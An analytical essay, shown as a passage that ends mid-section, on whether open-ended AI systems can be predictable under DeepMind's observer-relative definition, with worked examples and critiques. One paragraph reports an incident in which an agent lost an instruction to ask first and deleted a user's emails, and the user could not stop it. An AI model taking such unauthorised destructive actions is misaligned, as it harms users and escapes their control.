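# Whether an open-ended AI system can be predictable if novelty means unpredictability to an observer

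## The definition and the puzzle it raises

In artificial intelligence research, an open-ended system is one that keeps producing new things and has no final answer at which to stop. In most machine learning, by contrast, someone sets a problem, such as sorting photographs or winning at Go, and the run ends once a program has learned to solve it. Researchers usually compare open-ended systems to biological evolution, which has kept producing new organisms for billions of years. A widely used definition, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, makes growing unpredictability part of what "open-ended" means. This raises the question of whether such a system could ever be predictable, and whether that question is about AI systems at all or only about the meaning of a word.

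POET, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, is a simple example. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) put simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. The program starts with one flat course and one untrained neural network that steers a walker across it. It then repeatedly makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, so nobody designs the later courses. It also trains each walker further on its own course and tests the walkers on one another's courses, replacing a course's walker if another does better there. To keep new courses from being too hard or too easy, the program adds one only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where finishing with at least 230 counts as solving the course. It gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.

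In one episode, a walker on a flat course had learned to move forward without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the crouch made it stumble, and over several hundred rounds it learned to stand and jump. At round 1,175 POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The original croucher, given the same amount of training, reached 309 and never stood up. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is "no way to predict where and when stepping stones emerge". A stepping stone is a skill or solution that later turns out to help with something else, as learning to stand among the stumps helped on flat ground. Walkers trained from scratch on five of POET's hard courses never scored above 39.6, which is good evidence that earlier training on other courses matters. But this result compares training methods and doesn't test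 whether anyone could have forecast the courses.

The idea of open-endedness comes from artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in computers. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) explains that researchers in the field call the inventiveness of living nature "open-ended evolution". In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) treat evolution as one long run of a single algorithm whose output is the whole living world. Early researchers built artificial worlds, such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, hoping that complexity would grow rapidly in them. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed statistics to measure whether it had. One world, Geb, met the highest standard in Bedau's test, but observers could see that it fell far short of nature. Stanley and Lehman later devised novelty search, an algorithm that favours candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones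 rather than for doing better at a task. The difficulty of measuring open-endedness led Stanley and colleagues to suspect that judgements of it are partly subjective. For example, gears on a bicycle are an innovation only in a world that has hills, and only for someone who wants to climb them.

### The definition

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) deals with the subjectivity by defining open-endedness relative to an observer. Under this definition, a system is open-ended for an observer exactly when the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. "Novel" and "learnable" both have technical meanings here.

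The system is whatever produces a sequence of things, called artifacts. In POET, an artifact is a course together with its walker. The observer is a person or program that sees the artifacts as they arrive, cannot interfere with the system, and uses a statistical model to predict later artifacts. After seeing t artifacts, the observer has the model X̂ₜ. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong this model is about artifact T, so a higher loss means a less predictable artifact. The symbol E stands for an average over chance, which is roughly the average loss an observer would record by watching many identical copies of the system.

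The choice of loss also determines what counts as interesting, because it sets which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the real artifacts, make up others, and find those novel and learnable.

The novelty condition is:

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

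In words, for any time t and any artifact T that comes after t, some artifact T′ later than T has a higher expected loss under the observer's model as it stood at t.

The order of "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) matters, and the line can be read as a game. A challenger picks the time t at which the model freezes and a later artifact T. The defender then replies with an artifact T′ beyond T that the frozen model predicts even worse. Because the defender moves last, the reply can depend on both picks. For example, the defender might answer artifact 20 with artifact 23, but artifact 24 with artifact 5,000. So the next artifact need not be harder to predict, and the loss may fall for a long stretch. But the challenger can always name T′ as the new T, and the defender must then find a later artifact with a still higher loss, so the highest loss so far is exceeded again and again without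 end.

If "there exists" came first, the definition would require a single artifact to be harder to predict than all the others. A system that met it would reach a peak and then produce nothing more surprising, which is nearly the opposite of what the definition is meant to describe.

The novelty condition deliberately freezes the observer at time t, even though a real observer would go on learning. Hughes and colleagues compare it to the economist George Shackle's idea of "potential surprise", which is how surprised I would be by an outcome if, when it came, I still saw the world as I do today.

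The learnability condition is:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This time the artifact stays the same and the model changes. For any future artifact, an observer who has seen more of the history must have a lower expected loss than one who has seen less. The condition contains no "there exists", so every additional artifact has to help the observer predict every later one. Hughes and colleagues concede that this is "rather strict" and suggest a looser version, in which a longer history only has to be likely to help.

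Some invented losses show how the two conditions fit together.

| Model frozen after | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 | Artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 artifact | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 artifacts | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 artifacts | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Novelty requires every row to keep reaching new highs if the table is extended to the right. The dip at artifact 5 doesn't violate this, because higher numbers follow. Learnability requires the numbers in every column to fall at each step down, and a table can meet both requirements.

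No real observer watches for ever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a time limit. They count POET as open-ended for a human who tries to model its courses, but expect it to level off once the walkers can cross every terrain its settings can describe. In the follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), POET's developers also call the first version only a step towards open-ended algorithms.

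The observer need not be human, and the loss need not be a forecasting error. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) train an agent to cooperate with strangers in simple games, while another part of the program generates a stream of partners for it. They treat the partners as artifacts, the agent as the observer, and regret as the loss. Regret is how much worse the team does with this agent than with the partner's ideal teammate. They argue that novelty holds by construction because the program builds each new partner to maximise the current agent's regret. That means there is always a partner that the current agent struggles with. But the novelty condition concerns an agent frozen long ago, which is easy to overlook when applying the definition, and partners built to be hard for its successors need not be increasingly hard for that old agent.

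### Two televisions and a research student

Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to explain why the definition has two conditions. One shows uniform random noise. An observer can learn this noise, in the sense that with enough frames the observer's model comes to match the distribution behind it. After that, the only remaining errors are due to chance, and the expected loss is the same on every later frame. The observer still cannot reliably guess the individual dots, but the noise fails the novelty condition because it does not become *more* unpredictable.

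On the other television, someone with a remote control keeps switching to a channel with a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may bring something novel, but the old channels carry no information about the next one. A longer history does not lower the loss, and the system is not learnable. (Strictly, the channels would have to get stranger over time for the novelty condition to hold. If the same lottery picks every channel, a frozen model does equally badly on all of them, on average.)

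So the definition excludes mere arbitrariness by requiring learnability, and excludes anything an observer can finish learning by requiring novelty. Hughes and colleagues also use the noise example to argue that the language models of 2024 are not open-ended. A model trained on a fixed dataset can surprise an observer for a while, but an observer who can model that data will eventually stop being surprised.

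Novelty and learnability both depend on the observer, so a system is open-ended only relative to an observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but learn nothing from any of them. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand the designs but might find none of them new. For a human engineering student, the designs are both novel and learnable.

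Their fullest informal example is a research student who follows the papers of another laboratory, where the laboratory is the system and the papers are the artifacts. The student finds the work novel if, given what they know today, for any future paper there is a later one that would surprise them more. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. The student finds the work learnable if reading the earlier papers helps them predict the later ones. The loss represents what the student cares about, since they don't care which font a paper uses but care a great deal about a method that beats all earlier ones. A student who never reads the papers and thinks up a private line of research instead cannot judge the laboratory.

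The definition is meant to make precise a remark by the artificial life researcher Lisa Soros that observers of an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". The novelty condition corresponds to the surprise. The learnability condition corresponds to making sense in retrospect, but only roughly, because the formula measures whether past artifacts help predict future ones.

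### The puzzle

Hughes and colleagues themselves describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" when they discuss how people might steer them. From there it is a short step to an argument that seems to close the matter:

1. An open-ended system is one whose artifacts are increasingly unpredictable.
2. A predictable system is one whose artifacts are not unpredictable.
3. So no system is both open-ended and predictable.

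If this argument works, nobody needs to run POET, or anything else, to know that "predictable open-endedness" is a contradiction. However, the three lines omit details that the formula includes: who finds the artifact unpredictable, when the model used to judge this was frozen, and how far ahead the artifact is. People disagree about how restoring these details affects the argument.

They also disagree about what kind of claim the conclusion is. Two remarks about unexpected guests illustrate the difference. "An unexpected guest is one the host did not expect" is true by definition, so nothing that happens on any evening could count against it. "Unexpected guests are a nuisance" is a substantive claim about guests and hosts, and a few pleasant evenings could show it to be false. It is a mistake to defend the second remark with the certainty that belongs to the first. The host cannot learn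 from the definition whether anyone is at the door, whether the visitor means harm, or whether the neighbour saw the visitor coming.

The same slip is possible with AI, and there it would matter more, because companies are trying to build systems of this kind. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced a laboratory for self-improving AI in June 2026 and describes its work as building "open-ended, adaptive architectures". Even if the three-line argument is sound, it shows only that if a system is open-ended for some observer, then that observer cannot predict it in whatever sense the definition uses. It does not show that any such system is unforeseeable. The people who rely on a system have to find out whether it is open-ended for them, and Hughes and colleagues say this can be done by fixing the observer and measuring how well that observer predicts the system. If the predictions turn out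 well, the system does not count as open-ended for that observer, and the argument is not refuted.

The definition does not imply that open-ended systems are dangerous, either. A program that composed ever stranger chess problems could meet both conditions and hurt nobody. A system can also be unsafe without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues point out that if the artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for them, and the same complexity may well make it unsafe, since they can no longer give it informed oversight. Arguing that open-ended AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, therefore requires facts about systems and observers.

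The definition remains a standard point of reference, for instance in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), and there are four main positions on the puzzle. The first is to accept the argument. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that unpredictability is "structurally part of" open-endedness. The second is that novelty is always relative to an observer, so a stronger observer could forecast what surprises a weaker one. An oracle that knew perfect play in Go, for example, would find nothing new in a Go program. The third, more pessimistic position is that such an observer is conceivable, but nobody has one or could get one for the systems that matter. The fourth is that the definition is at fault and novelty should not mean unpredictability. This position gains some support from rival definitions, such as the one Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition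 for Open-Ended Learning*, base on how much useful information an agent must keep acquiring in order to improve.

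## The view that unpredictability is part of the concept

According to the three-line argument, predictable open-endedness is impossible by definition, like a surprise party that the guest of honour helped to plan, because knowing the plan removes the surprise. If engineers stopped users' forecasting errors from reaching new highs, the system would no longer be open-ended for those users under the DeepMind definition.

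There is a good reason to want a definition with this consequence, since the novelty condition is what rules out the television showing static.

Hughes and colleagues write as if they accept the consequence. They call open-ended systems unpredictable "by design" and, when discussing how society should prepare, say that the artifacts of such systems "will by definition appear novel". The second phrase is stronger, because "by design" could mean only that engineers aim for unpredictability and might one day aim for something else, whereas "by definition" means that the artifacts will appear novel whatever the engineers aim for.

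### The derivation

Sheth and colleagues present this view as a derivation in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which argues that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They mention rival definitions of open-endedness based on evolution and on endless search, but choose DeepMind's because it suits machine learning and lets them describe risks relative to an observer.

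Their observer has a model that gives a probability to every artifact the system might produce. They assume that a lower loss goes with a higher probability: if the model does better on one artifact than on another, it gave the first a higher probability. They say this holds for common losses such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The novelty condition then supplies, for every future artifact, a later one with a higher expected loss. Sheth and colleagues conclude that the later one also has a lower expected probability. In symbols, with Pₜ(T) for the probability that the model frozen at time t gives to artifact T:

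∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[Pₜ(T′)] < E[Pₜ(T)]

They infer from this that unpredictability is "structurally part of" open-endedness. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries. Some of its future discoveries may be harmless and others may help people make dangerous biological agents, and an observer today can hardly tell which kind it will make.

Sheth and colleagues also make claims about unpredictability that do not come from the derivation. They say that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward, is easier to forecast because its reward is fixed, and that open-ended systems have no fixed reward. That may be true of many systems, but the definition does not require it. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players, although it trained towards the fixed goal of winning.

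Sheth and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an agent built with the OpenClaw software filled up its working memory, lost an instruction to ask first, and began deleting a user's emails. The user did not foresee the failure and could not stop it remotely. But a program with one fixed task could lose an instruction in the same way, and the example includes no measurement of whether the agent met either condition. The incident is evidence for a substantive claim about long-running agents. It does not strengthen the definitional argument, which does not depend on it.

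### Surprise in definitions of creativity

Research on human creativity offers a precedent for building surprise into a concept of this kind. Psychologists have argued for decades about what makes an idea creative. The most common answer is that it must be original and useful, but some researchers add surprise. The psychologist Jerome Bruner wrote in 1962 of "effective surprise", and the philosopher Margaret Boden required a creative idea to be novel, valuable and surprising. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) presents both as forerunners and takes its own three criteria from US patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field.

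Simonton, also a psychologist, multiplies the three qualities instead of adding them. With addition, an aeroplane made of cinder blocks would score well for originality despite never leaving the ground, and someone who reinvented the wheel today would score well for usefulness. With multiplication, a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, gives the formula as:

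c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the idea comes to the person straight away, so 1 − p measures originality. The idea's eventual usefulness is u, and v is how much the person already knows about whether the idea will work, so 1 − v measures surprise. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 has a creativity of about 0.4. If the person had been certain from the start how useful the idea would be, v would be 1 and the creativity would be zero, however original and useful the idea was. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula has zero creativity for this reason, even if the answer looks unusual.

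Simonton's formula is a close precedent for the definitional view. It assigns zero creativity to an idea whose success is fully known in advance, so no method could produce highly creative ideas of that kind. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019), in *Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility*, bring the formula even closer to the DeepMind definition. They describe creative ideas as those that provide both usefulness and learning, and argue that surprise accounts for most of the learning.

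The match is not exact, though. Simonton's surprise concerns whether an idea will work, while the DeepMind loss can concern any feature of the artifact that the observer chose beforehand. Simonton's observer is also the creator, whereas Hughes and colleagues put the observer outside the system. Surprise in Simonton's sense also differs from low probability. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) compares two outputs of a random number generator, 5446322662 and 9999999999. Both have a probability of one in ten billion, but only the second would make people suspect a fault. An observer who expects random digits has the same cross-entropy loss on both, about 33 bits.

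A definition can make surprise essential to creativity without requiring an invention to surprise everyone, because surprise is relative to a person. In the 1870s, two inventors in the Californian goldfields independently arrived at the same water wheel. Hesse saw it as a fairly obvious extension of an earlier device and didn't apply for a patent. Pelton reached it through a lucky accident with splashing water, found it surprising, and patented it. The wheels were identical and equally useful, but Pelton's was more creative by Simonton's formula because he had known less about where the idea would lead.

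### The charge of tautology

Simonton used the three-part definition to settle a seemingly factual dispute about how creative people work. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creativity depends on "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, try them out, and keep the ones that do. Variation can be blind without being random. Someone who tries every combination of a lock in order is still blind, because they don't know which one will open it. Critics objected that expertise guides creative people towards good ideas.

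In a 2012 paper, Simonton claims to prove Campbell's view that creativity requires blind variation. He defines a surprising idea as one whose usefulness the creator did not know in advance. Without that knowledge, the creator can separate useful ideas from useless ones only by trying them. Since creativity requires surprise, it also requires these blind trials. His 2013 paper adds a measure of the opposite quality, "sightedness", s = p × u × v. A perfectly sighted idea is the first to come to mind (p), is useful (u), and was already known to be useful (v). Higher p and v raise sightedness but lower creativity, so no idea can score high on both.

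A proof this short looks as if its conclusion follows only from the choice of words. Simonton raises this objection in the 2013 paper, asking whether the theory has become a tautology, like the statement that all bachelors are unmarried men. He replies that a graph of bachelors against unmarried men would be a single point, while a graph of creativity against sightedness is roughly a triangle. Ideas at the sighted end all have low creativity scores, while those at the blind end range from the lowest scores to the highest. The formula also implies that most ideas have low scores and very few have high ones.

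This reply is only partly successful. The sloping edge of the triangle follows from the two formulas by arithmetic. For a given sightedness s, creativity is greatest when u = 1 and p = v = √s, which makes it (1 − √s)². An idea with a sightedness of 0.25, for instance, can have a creativity of at most 0.25. No survey of inventors could find an idea above that edge, and Simonton drew the graph from simulated combinations of values, not from real ideas. Like many theorems, the triangle shows that definitions can have consequences nobody noticed, but observation could not refute those consequences. The prediction about skewed scores is a little more testable, because it also depends on how p, u and v vary among real ideas.

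By 2022 Simonton concedes that the theory "now seems like a tautological proposition" and gives a better reply by naming observations that would count against it. If creators don't know what will work, they should produce many useless attempts. The quality of their attempts should also rise and fall instead of steadily improving, so that they sometimes return to one they had put aside. Simonton finds both patterns in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, but grants that single cases cannot confirm a theory. Simonton also accepts that the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

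That makes the theory testable, but the test concerns a different part from the one Simonton proved. The formula doesn't include the number or order of a person's attempts. If geniuses usually succeeded on their first try, Campbell's picture of repeated trial and error would be wrong, but an idea known in advance to work would still have a creativity of zero.

Other critics have made similar complaints without calling the theory a tautology. Kronfeldner, a philosopher writing in 2010, before the three-part formula, held that the dispute over blind variation was about how to interpret the facts, not the facts themselves. Gabora (2015), in *Probing the mind behind the (literal and figurative) lightbulb*, objects that the surviving notion of blindness fails to distinguish the theory from its rivals. Gabora also questions the evidence, arguing that an inventor who picks up an abandoned design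 does not return to the understanding they had when they drew it, and that an apparently useless idea may lead to a useful one. Simonton admits that anyone can escape the theory by rejecting the definition, but defends the definition as more useful. For example, it distinguishes an expert from someone who guessed right, which a definition based only on originality and usefulness cannot do.

In the derivation about open-ended AI, we should likewise separate what follows from the meanings of the words from what requires evidence. The derivation also has two gaps of its own.

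### From one observer to any observer

The novelty condition refers to one given observer's model, but Sheth and colleagues state that their result holds "for any observer". Nothing in their derivation justifies this change, and a system that one observer can't predict may still be predictable to another.

The phrase can be read harmlessly as "any observer for whom the system is open-ended". The result holds on that reading, but it can't support the conclusion Sheth and colleagues draw from it, that open-ended systems are "intrinsically unpredictable". An intrinsic property, such as a parcel's weight, does not depend on who is observing. Open-endedness in the DeepMind sense does, much as a person is a stranger only in relation to other people.

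To reach the stronger conclusion, Sheth and colleagues would also need to assume that the system is open-ended for every possible observer. They don't argue for this, and the definition they chose doesn't support it, since Hughes and colleagues illustrate that definition with an alien who finds nothing new in aircraft designs that a human student cannot predict. Elsewhere Sheth and colleagues speak of artifacts that are novel and learnable "to humans", which is sensible in a paper about human safety. But humans also differ as observers. A specialist and a newcomer who watch the same system have different models and different losses, so the system may be open-ended for only one of them.

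### From a higher loss to a lower probability

The other gap is mathematical, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the observer. The novelty condition compares *expected* losses, which are averages over possible outcomes, while the conclusion compares expected probabilities. For any single outcome, a higher cross-entropy loss means a lower probability, but an artifact with a higher average loss than another can also have a higher average probability.

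The table has three invented cases. In each, the observer has given some probability to the outcome, and the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10 bits.

| Artifact | Probability the observer gave to what turned up | Expected loss | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
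| A | Always 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 four times in five, otherwise 0.001 | 2.0 bits | 0.79 |
| C | 0.75 three times in four, otherwise about 0.00024 | 3.3 bits | 0.56 |

Suppose B comes after A. The expected loss has doubled, so B meets the novelty condition for a later artifact. By the reasoning of Sheth and colleagues, B should also have a lower expected probability, but it has a higher one. Four times in five, the observer is almost exactly right and the loss is close to zero. One time in five, the observer is confidently wrong, and the loss of about 10 bits is enough to outweigh all the successes.

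The result in B does not depend on the observer's overconfidence in giving 99 per cent to something that happens 80 per cent of the time. In C, the observer gives 75 per cent to one outcome and divides the other 25 per cent equally among 1,024 rarities, and those are the true chances. The expected loss is more than three times that of A, yet the expected probability is still higher than A's.

A single pair of artifacts doesn't refute the derivation, because some other later artifact might still have the lower expected probability that the derivation predicts. But the pattern can continue forever. Suppose that, from the third artifact onwards, artifact n has a 1/n chance of being something the observer had almost ruled out, with a loss of n² bits, and that otherwise the observer gave it a probability of 0.99. These errors add n bits to the expected loss of artifact n, so the expected loss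 rises without limit. The errors also become rarer, though, so the expected probability rises towards 0.99 and never falls from one artifact to the next. The example can also meet the learnability condition, because the loss from each error can shrink slightly with every artifact the observer has seen.

The expected probability can never be less than 2 to the power of minus the expected loss, which is about 0.25 for B and 0.5 for A. A rising loss therefore lowers this minimum, but the expected probability can stay far above it.

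Sheth and colleagues could easily repair the derivation by choosing a loss equal to one minus the probability, so that the two averages always move in opposite directions. They could also keep cross-entropy and state their conclusion in terms of expected loss, which amounts to restating the novelty condition. Neither repair makes open-ended systems look safer. An observer who is nearly always right but occasionally wrong by a huge margin may be in more danger than one who is always unsure, because long runs of success encourage trust. The counterexample still shows that "increasingly unpredictable" can't simply mean "less and less often predicted correctly".

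### What is still true by definition

The statement that remains after both corrections is that if a system is open-ended for this observer, it is increasingly hard for this observer to predict. "Hard to predict" must be used here in the novelty condition's sense, that the expected loss of a model frozen at any time keeps reaching new highs. With that meaning, the defenders of the definitional view are right that no observation could refute the statement, just as none could refute the one about bachelors.

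It is also only a conditional, and it contains nothing about harm, for which Sheth and colleagues introduce a separate quantity. They call an artifact acceptably safe if its expected harm, as the observer judges it, is below some threshold. They describe how a later artifact might exceed that threshold, but whether one will depends on the system. They acknowledge the same limit for alignment, meaning agreement with human values, and write that its failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone".

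The conditional also doesn't identify the systems it applies to. Sheth and colleagues write that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use and that many present-day agents lie between static programs and open-ended ones. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Hughes and colleagues informally judge it to be open-ended for a human observer, because a person trying to forecast its abilities would keep meeting new ones for a while. But results from training AdA suggest that the novelty starts to level off after about a month, because the tasks are not rich enough and the agent's neural network is too small. They expect that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended.

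## What the formula rules out and what it allows

The three-line argument treats unpredictability as a single property that a system either has or lacks for a given observer. The novelty condition describes something narrower. To find out exactly what contradicts it, we can negate it, which means exchanging "for every" and "there exists" and reversing the inequality:

∃t, ∃T > t, ∀T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] ≤ E[ℓ(t, T)]

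The novelty condition fails if, for some time t and some later artifact T, no artifact after T has a higher expected loss under the model frozen at t. Only finitely many artifacts lie between t and T, so either T or one of them has the highest expected loss of any artifact after t. The condition therefore fails exactly when the expected loss of some frozen model has a maximum, which later artifacts may equal.

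This is the only kind of predictability that the novelty condition excludes, and it depends on whether the observer's expected loss has a maximum, not on how high that maximum is. Suppose a television shows pure noise with so wide a spread that the observer's squared error averages a million on every frame. The next frame already reaches the maximum, so the noise is not novel. Or suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. If the observer is certain to guess some future artifact wrongly, the expected loss on that artifact is 1 and no later artifact can exceed it, so the system fails the novelty condition by being as unpredictable as this loss can measure.

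A system is not open-ended if it fails the condition at even one time t. If an observer works the system out after a thousand years, and the loss of the model frozen then has a maximum, the system was never open-ended for that observer, even if the losses of all earlier models keep rising. The time-limited version of the definition, which Hughes and colleagues apply to every t and T below some limit, has a related oddity. It requires the last artifact before the limit to be followed by a less predictable one, which can only come after the limit, when the observer has stopped watching.

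The three-line argument therefore works only if "predictable" means "having a maximum expected loss", which is not what people usually mean when they ask for a predictable machine.

### Three processes that meet both conditions

Three toy processes, invented here rather than taken from the literature on open-endedness, show how much predictability remains possible. In each, the observer predicts a number, the loss is the squared error, and the observer already knows the exact rule that generates the numbers. Watching the process reveals its current state but nothing more about how it works.

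The simplest is a random walk. At each step a walker moves by a random amount with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, for example by tossing a coin and going one pace left or right. The best forecast of every future position is the present position. The variances of independent steps add up, so the expected squared error equals the horizon:

E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

The novelty condition holds because artifact T + 1 always has a higher expected loss than artifact T. The learnability condition holds because an observer who has seen more of the walk has fewer steps left to forecast. So the random walk is open-ended for this observer, even though the observer has nothing left to discover about it.

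This result conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' claim that taking the expectation "collapses" aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty due to chance. Averaging removes the luck of a particular run but leaves the size of the typical error. That size stays constant for the noisy television but grows for the random walk, where the effects of chance accumulate.

Zhu and Van Roy make a related criticism, that a system can be novel and learnable without gaining any information that improves its performance. The random walk is an extreme case, since the walker never gets better at anything.

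The second process drifts back towards its average:

X(t) = 0.9 · X(t−1) + noise, where the noise has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.0019

We can think of X as the number of degrees by which a heated room is above or below its thermostat setting of 20°C. Each reading keeps nine tenths of the previous deviation and adds a small disturbance. For a forecast h steps ahead, the expected squared error is:

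0.0019 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81^(h−1)) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.81^h)

The expected squared error rises with every step but never reaches 0.01. The novelty condition holds because the error keeps rising, and learnability holds because a shorter horizon means a smaller error. The typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error, is always less than a tenth of a degree. If the disturbances are evenly spread between −0.0755 and +0.0755, which gives the right variance, every forecast will be within 0.76 degrees of the actual reading. Someone can therefore rely on the forecast to decide whether they will need a jumper in this room in fifty years.

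In the third process, the walker moves as in the random walk, but each artifact also includes the walker's next position. The loss still depends only on the walker's position. The observer's error is zero one step ahead and h − 1 at a horizon of h steps, because the observer already knows the next step. Both conditions hold again.

| Horizon | Random walk | Heated room | Announced walk |
|---|---|---|---|
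| 1 step | 1 | 0.0019 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 0.0034 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.0088 | 9 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 0.0099997 | 49 |

If the walker announced its next two positions exactly, the strict learnability condition would fail, because the loss would already be zero two steps ahead and seeing the next artifact could not lower it. But the announcements could cover a thousand steps without violating the condition if they were very slightly inaccurate and became more accurate as each step approached. The definition therefore allows an open-ended system to give its observer long and reliable notice of what it will do.

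The heated room shows that "increasingly unpredictable" does not mean "very unpredictable". Both conditions only compare expected losses with each other, so dividing every loss by a million would not change whether a system counts as open-ended. Open-endedness therefore doesn't imply any particular amount of error.

A worse forecast can make the same room stop counting as open-ended. Suppose the observer guesses 20°C every time. Once the room has settled into its usual pattern, the expected squared error of this guess is 0.01 at every horizon. No later horizon has a larger error, so the novelty condition fails, even though the careful forecasts were more accurate at every horizon.

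### How the choice of loss can reverse the verdict

The same artifacts can be open-ended under one loss and not under another, because different losses measure how well the observer predicts different features. For example, the walker who tosses a coin and goes one pace left or right produces an open-ended walk if the loss measures the error in position. The walk is not novel under two other losses. If the loss measures only whether the observer correctly predicts an odd or even position, it is always zero, because odd and even positions alternate. If each artifact also records the latest coin toss, and the loss concerns only that toss, the expected loss is the same at every horizon, as with the noisy television.

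The definition allows all three losses, because the observer can choose any of them before knowing anything about the walker. The choice should depend on what the forecast is for. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a decision and derives the measure of uncertainty from the loss that a wrong decision would cause. If a person must name one number and is scored by squared error, the right measure of their uncertainty is the variance. If they must give probabilities and are scored by cross-entropy, it is the entropy, the average number of bits of surprise they expect. Two people facing different decisions may therefore need different measures.

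So one person can find a system both open-ended and predictable. Someone who uses an AI agent to write software might find its designs increasingly hard to predict, yet correctly predict every time that it will not delete their files. The definition gives each observer only one loss, so this person formally counts as two observers. Predicting correctly that the agent will not delete files also doesn't show that the person can predict other harms, such as whether it will leak a password.

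### Potential surprise and the frozen model

The random walk also shows why the definition needs a frozen model, which measures how far the artifacts have moved from a fixed starting point. If the observer kept learning and forecast only the next position, the expected squared error would not rise. It would stay at 1, or at 0 in the announced walk. Similarly, a student who reads every paper from another laboratory might find each new one about as surprising as the last, even though the laboratory now does things the student could not have imagined ten years ago.

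The definition shares this fixed starting point with Shackle's potential surprise. According to *Potential surprise* (2010), Shackle introduced the idea in a 1949 book, *Expectation in Economics*, to describe the expectations that guide investors and others in a market. Someone deciding whether to build a factory has to imagine future outcomes using only what they know today. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, makes a similar point about risk analysis, which must rest on the knowledge available at the time and so can leave people open to surprises.

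Shackle's theory differs from the DeepMind definition in other ways. Derbyshire stresses in an earlier paper, *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, that the theory uses plausibility instead of probability and concentrates on extreme outcomes. Shackle thought that people making important decisions often cannot list everything that might happen. Probabilities have to add up to one, so adding a forgotten possibility means changing the others. Potential surprise is a degree of disbelief, and its values don't have to add up to a fixed total, so several rival outcomes can all be entirely unsurprising.

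Hughes and colleagues keep Shackle's fixed viewpoint but replace disbelief with the loss of a statistical model. They add that, "somewhat imprecisely", an open-ended system causes Knightian uncertainty in an observer who is learning. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty, which nobody can put numbers on, from measurable risk. But the observer of the random walk can put numbers on the uncertainty. A hundred steps ahead, the expected squared error is 100, and the walker will be within 20 paces of its present position about 95 per cent of the time. The observer knows in advance how wrong the forecasts are likely to be and can allow for it, much as an insurer does. The formula therefore includes ordinary risks that Knight and Shackle set apart from true uncertainty.

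The formula can also exclude the kind of surprise that interested Shackle most. Suppose the observer's model leaves out a possibility and so gives it a probability of zero. Under cross-entropy, the loss is infinite if that possibility occurs, so the expected loss of artifact T is infinite if there is any real chance that it will occur in T. No later artifact can exceed this, so the novelty condition fails. A modeller can avoid the problem by giving a small probability to everything, but this requires a way to describe outcomes that nobody has thought of.

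### The probabilistic and compression variants

Hughes and colleagues regard their definition as one of several possible versions. In symbols, their looser learnability condition, under which a longer history need only be likely to help, is:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

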